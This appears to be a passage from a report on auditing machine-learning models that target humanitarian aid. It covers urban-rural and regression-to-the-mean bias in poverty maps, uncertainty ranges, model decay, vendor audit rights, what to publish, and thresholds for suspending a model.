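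Aiken and colleagues tried two corrections. One shifts the predictions so that the urban and rural averages match those in the survey. This helped in many countries, but it always moves aid towards rural areas, so it can make things worse where the map misses the urban poor. The other gives urban and rural areas fixed shares of the places, based on how many poor areas each has in the survey. This brought the urban-rural split close to the survey's. Both corrections need a reliable list of which areas are urban. When the researchers used satellite images to guess which areas were urban, the corrections helped little.

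### Predictions pulled towards the average

Part of the rural shortfall comes from a tendency shared by nearly all prediction models. A model trained to keep its average error low predicts a value near the middle of the range when an image is unclear, so it underestimates both the poverty of very poor places and the wealth of rich ones.

Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud (2025), in *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*, used surveys from about 69,000 locations in 30 African countries to measure how much a model's predictions understate differences in wealth. Wealth was scored from 0 to 100, based on what households own. The model explained about 75% of the variation, which is near the best that such models achieve, but when two places differed by 10 points in the survey, its predictions differed by only 7.9 on average.

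Suppose the average is 32 and a programme covers villages below 15. A village that really scores 12 is 20 points below the average. The model will typically place it only 15.8 points below, at about 16, so it will miss out.

A simple correction reverses the squeeze. The analyst fits the line

prediction = k × true wealth + m

to surveyed places that the model has not seen, then calculates (prediction − m)/k for all the others. Here k is 0.79 and m is 6.7, so the village at 16.2 moves back to 12. The correction works on average, not for each village, and it magnifies random errors too. It also leaves the order of places unchanged. It can therefore help a programme with a fixed cut-off like this one, but it makes no difference to a programme like Novissi, which covered the 100 lowest-ranked cantons.

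The researchers' other method, Tweedie's correction, adjusts each prediction by an amount that depends on how common similar predictions are. It reduced the average error for districts from 2.67 to 2.39 points. The researchers warn that neither method removes every kind of bias.

The same compression affects anyone who uses a map to judge whether aid worked. If a programme raised wealth by 5 points, comparing uncorrected predictions would show a gain of only about 4.

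### How uncertain a map is

Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Point Predictions*, examined how far a single prediction could be from the truth. Their model explained 75% of the variation in wealth across 38 African countries. For each neighbourhood, they calculated a range that should contain its true wealth 90% of the time. The typical range was 28.7 points wide on the 100-point index. For an average neighbourhood, it would run from 18, where homes have basic floors and few possessions, to 47, where homes have televisions and refrigerators.

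With the poverty line set at 20 points, the model's single best estimates misclassified 20% of the neighbourhoods below the line as above it, and 13% of those above the line as below it. A programme that relied only on the map would have excluded one in five poor neighbourhoods.

Their alternative lets the model leave a case undecided. They set aside surveyed neighbourhoods that the model had not seen and split them into those below the line and those above it. For each group, they adjusted the model's ranges until only 5% fell entirely on the wrong side. A neighbourhood whose range crosses the line counts as undecided. The method classified 69% of neighbourhoods and left 31% for someone to survey.

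This is a sensible way to decide where to send people, and it lets an agency choose a limit on exclusion error in advance. In simulations for 17 countries, a version of the method that also decided where to pay for surveys delivered more aid per eligible neighbourhood than any other practical strategy. However, the simulated budget equalled the cost of surveying every neighbourhood, so the strategy of surveying them all left no money for aid. With a larger budget, the method's advantage would be smaller.

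An auditor should also read the 5% limit carefully, because it holds on average across all neighbourhoods. The error could be 3% in most of a country and 30% in one minority region. The limit also holds only if the surveyed neighbourhoods resemble those where the agency uses the map. Pettersson and colleagues recommend a small, recent survey in each region where a programme operates.

### A fairer flood ranking in Bangladesh

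Some researchers try to remove bias while training the model. Yesmin and Akter (2025) did this for Bangladesh's 2022 floods in *Toward Equitable Recovery*, using data on 87 sub-districts in 11 districts. One part of their system predicts the damage in each sub-district from factors such as poverty, flood depth and broken wells. Another part predicts the district from the information the first part uses. Training rewards the system for accurate damage predictions and penalises it when the district is predicted correctly.

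The largest gap between districts' average predictions fell from $6.5 million to $3.8 million, while the share of variation explained fell from 81% to 78%. Yesmin and Akter present this as fairer aid with a small loss of accuracy.

Their measure of need is weak, though, because the model predicts damage in dollars and richer people have more to lose. If a flood does $2,000 of damage to a brick house and washes away a bamboo hut worth $300, the brick house counts nearly seven times as much, even though the family in the hut lost its home. The final ranking reduces this bias a little, because 40% of it comes from a vulnerability score that includes poverty. A better measure would be how many families lack shelter or food, or what share of their belongings they lost.

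The fairness test is also doubtful because it rewards similar predictions for all districts, although the flood did not hit them equally. The flood covered 94% of Sunamganj district, which had $160 million of damage. Making the predictions for Sunamganj more like those for its neighbours may hide a real difference. Yesmin and Akter say they want to correct historical bias in aid, but the model learns from damage estimates, not past aid decisions, so the study can't show whether it corrects that bias.

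In the Haor, the wetland region that includes Sunamganj, the average error fell from $3.50 million to $2.89 million. Elsewhere it rose from $2.12 million to $2.89 million, so the average errors became equal partly because accuracy got worse outside the Haor.

The test set had only 17 sub-districts, and some of the figures conflict. The paper puts the total damage at $405.5 million, but its average per sub-district, multiplied by the 87 sub-districts, gives about $708 million. It also reports the remaining difference in error between the regions as $0.67 million in one passage and zero in another. An agency shouldn't base decisions on this model. The agency could learn more by measuring need in each district after a flood and comparing how many families in need the ranking would leave out.

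### How fast accuracy falls

A model that passes an audit this year may fail next year. Aiken, Ohlenburg and Blumenstock (2023), in *Moving targets*, used ten years of national surveys from four African countries to measure how proxy means tests lose accuracy over time. The average error was 42.4% with fresh data and rose by 1.7 percentage points for each year without an update. Programmes typically update every five to eight years, by which time the error would be about 51% to 56%. In a version with six countries, Aiken and colleagues estimated the rise at 1.5 to 1.9 points a year. The Bangladesh targeting study cited a much steeper loss of nine points a year, so agencies have good reason to measure the loss in their own models.

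About three-quarters of the decline came from outdated household answers and the rest from the formula. Asking families the same questions again therefore helps more than buying a better algorithm. Aiken and colleagues recommend updating both the answers and the formula every one to three years in most programmes.

An auditor can use one new survey to separate the error caused by old answers from the error caused by an old formula. Scoring the old answers with the old formula gives the current error. Scoring the new answers with the old formula shows how much re-interviewing would reduce that error, and scoring them with a new formula shows how much further it could fall.

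For phone data, the auditor can compare records from different periods. *Model Decay CDR Wealth Prediction in Haiti* describes a suitable design with three four-month periods. The first begins just after a survey in December 2018. The second and third begin one and two years after the first, and the third ends just before a follow-up survey.

A model can do well on data from the year it was trained on and badly on data from another year, as the title of the World Bank's *Best within years, wrong across years* suggests. Testing the model on a held-back part of the same year's survey won't reveal this kind of decay.

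A sudden shock harms a model's accuracy more than slow ageing does. World Bank researchers explain on the Bank's Data Blog that a family's welfare can collapse while its house, belongings and education stay the same. Those are the model's inputs, so no algorithm can detect the fall from them. After a flood, a price rise or a ration cut, an agency shouldn't wait for the next scheduled audit.

Residents' choices of who should receive aid may stay accurate for longer than a proxy means test. *A hybrid approach to targeting social assistance* (2022) describes research from Burkina Faso in which the test was at first better than residents at finding poor households, but fell behind within a year. Both became less accurate, but residents seem to have given more weight to traits that predicted future poverty.

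### What staff did with the scores

Even a fair model can lead to an unfair distribution. The auditor should compare the model's list, the list that staff approved and the list of people who actually collected food. If the model selected 500 herding households and only 420 collected food, staff may have removed the other 80, or those households may never have heard that they qualified, which would need a different remedy.

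An audit works only if the agency keeps records. In Barcelona, staff chose the search terms and the final shortlist without writing down why. The service also kept no record of the candidates the platform filtered out, so nobody could check whether it had treated them fairly. Aid agencies should keep the whole scored list, including everyone below the cut-off, along with each override and its reason. The auditor needs these records to see what reviewers changed, as well as planted errors to see what they missed.

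One audit isn't enough, because a service's results can change over time. In Barcelona, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. An audit of 2017 alone would have described the service quite differently from an audit of 2022 alone.

### Who should do the audit

The people who built a model know it best, but they have reasons to judge it leniently. Even so, the researchers who helped build Novissi's model published its high error rates. However, accuracy tests, such as theirs and the blind test of the formula for Syrian refugees in Lebanon, don't cover everything that happens after a household gets its score.

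Outside auditors are more independent, but whoever pays them can limit what they examine. The funding for the Barcelona audit restricted it to bias and fairness, so it did not assess privacy or governance in any depth. Because UN agencies have immunity, outside auditors can examine them only by invitation. Donors can make their grants conditional on that invitation, and they should also ask to approve the auditor's terms of reference.

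How much an auditor can find out depends on access. An auditor who can only submit invented households and read the scores can still learn a lot about a proxy means test, because changing one answer at a time reveals the weight of each. This won't work for a phone-based model with a thousand inputs. Galdón-Clavell cites research arguing that serious audits need access to the inside of a system and to records of how the organisation developed and uses it. Her own team had five years of Barcelona's decisions but never saw how the platform matched and ranked candidates. Barcelona Activa, which was responsible for the results, had not seen this either.

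### Putting access in the contract

A vendor has little reason to let an agency audit its model after a sale, so the agency has to secure access before it signs. Many agencies may not realise that they are buying a model. Coppi (2026) drew partly on 70 interviews for *Reinventing Humanitarian Aid Procurement for the Age of AI*, a report for the digital rights group Access Now. He found that algorithms mostly enter aid organisations through updates to products they already use. For example, a database that only stored registrations might begin to rank them after an update. He advises agencies to assume that any outside system they can't audit may contain an algorithm.

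In an appendix, Coppi, in *Suggested foundations for a digital service framework in the algorithmic age*, lists safeguards for contracts. They include disclosure of any use of AI, clear ownership of data and models, liability for errors, a safe way to leave the contract, penalties, and remedies for people the system harms. The list doesn't mention a right to audit, which the SAFE AI framework does ask for. For a targeting model, that right needs some detail:

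- The vendor gives the agency's chosen auditor the model, its weights and a description of its training data within ten working days. The auditor may have to keep them confidential.
- The agency can run as many test households through the model as it likes.
- The vendor keeps every version that produced a list until all appeals and audits of that list are over.
- Nobody changes the model between lists without telling the agency what changed.
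- The auditor can publish the error rates, including bad ones.
- If the vendor refuses access, the agency can withhold payment and leave with a usable copy of its data.

Some vendors will refuse these terms or charge more for them. A small charity may have no bargaining power, but several charities that use the same product can negotiate together. If the vendor still refuses, a ten-question scorecard that anyone can inspect is probably the better choice, even if the vendor claims its model is slightly more accurate.

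### How much to publish

Evidence from Colombia supports agencies' fear that people would cheat if they knew the formula, though officials seem to have done much of the cheating. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2011) found that after local officials received the formula for the country's household poverty score, a suspicious number of households began to score just low enough to qualify. The increase was larger where elections for mayor were more competitive.

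Families may have less room to cheat than the people who enter their data. In a national experiment studied by Banerjee and colleagues (2020), the Indonesian government added questions about flat-screen televisions and SIM cards to its poverty census in randomly chosen provinces. Six months later, households there reported fewer televisions in a separate survey, but the effect then faded, and television sales did not change. Hiding the formula from applicants may therefore do little to prevent manipulation if everyone who enters data can still see it.

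An auditor can look for the Colombian pattern without knowing who cheated. If 900 households score just inside the cut-off and 400 just outside, while the neighbouring score bands hold about 650 each, somebody has probably adjusted the answers. Staff can then revisit some of the 900 households.

Publication can also endanger people. A table of error rates by ethnic group and camp block might show an armed group where 12 minority families live. The weights of a model that uses phone data might reveal which calling patterns distinguish one community from another.

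The agency can give different people different amounts of detail.

| Who | What they can see | What the agency withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Purpose, kind of model, types of data, survey dates, error rates with margins for large groups, results of appeals | Weights, exact cut-off, small groups, detailed maps |
| Each household | The facts that decided its own case | Other households' data |
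| Legal aid groups and trusted community representatives | The full list of traits, area averages and results for smaller groups, in confidence | Names and exact weights |
| Independent auditor | Weights, code, training data, all scores and overrides | Names, except where a visit requires them |
| Parties to a conflict | Only what everyone sees | Everything else |

In a peaceful country, the agency can publish much more, including area averages. It can also publish a formula's weights once it has replaced that formula, although this helps people cheat if the new one is similar. In a war, even the list of trusted representatives may need to stay private. Deciding what to share with the host government is difficult when that government helps run the programme and is also fighting in the conflict. The agency should decide what the government will see before collecting the data.

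Before anyone knows the result of the audit, the agency should commit to publishing it. New York City requires employers to have hiring algorithms audited for bias every year. A study that Galdón-Clavell cites found that only 5% of the employers covered had posted a report, and that 96% of the published audits showed passing scores. Readers can't tell whether nearly all the tools are fair or employers with bad results kept quiet.

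### Findings that should stop the model

The agency should also decide in advance how it will respond to bad audit results, because by the time they arrive it will want to protect its list of recipients, its distribution date and its contract. The thresholds below are suggestions, and a programme could reasonably choose others.

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| The model does no better than a lottery or a short scorecard | Stop using it for new lists |
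| It misses people in need from one group at least 10 points more often than others, and a second sample confirms this | Stop removing people in that group from aid, and correct the model before the next list |
| A shock has hit since the last interviews | Remove nobody on the basis of old answers |
| Reviewers catch few planted errors | Stop any removals that depend on their checks |
| The vendor refuses the auditor access | Take no further lists from that vendor |
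| Data have reached a party to the conflict | Stop collecting them, warn the people affected and delete whatever the programme doesn't need |

In the camp, herding families in need are 31 percentage points more likely to miss out on aid than other families in need. The limit is 10 points, so the agency would have to act even though the model's overall exclusion error is still 20%.

The agency needs a fallback it can use the same week it stops the model, such as equal shares, the previous list or simple categories, so that people keep receiving food. Without one, managers will find reasons to keep a bad model running, and they may be right to, since a bad list still feeds more people than no list.

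Someone also needs the authority to act on the finding and a deadline for doing so. The 2022 audit of WFP's Palestine operations warned of unassessed data risks four years before the Gaza breach, and it isn't publicly clear what WFP changed in between. If the published finding named a responsible manager and a deadline, donors and the people on the list could at least ask why if the deadline passed without action.
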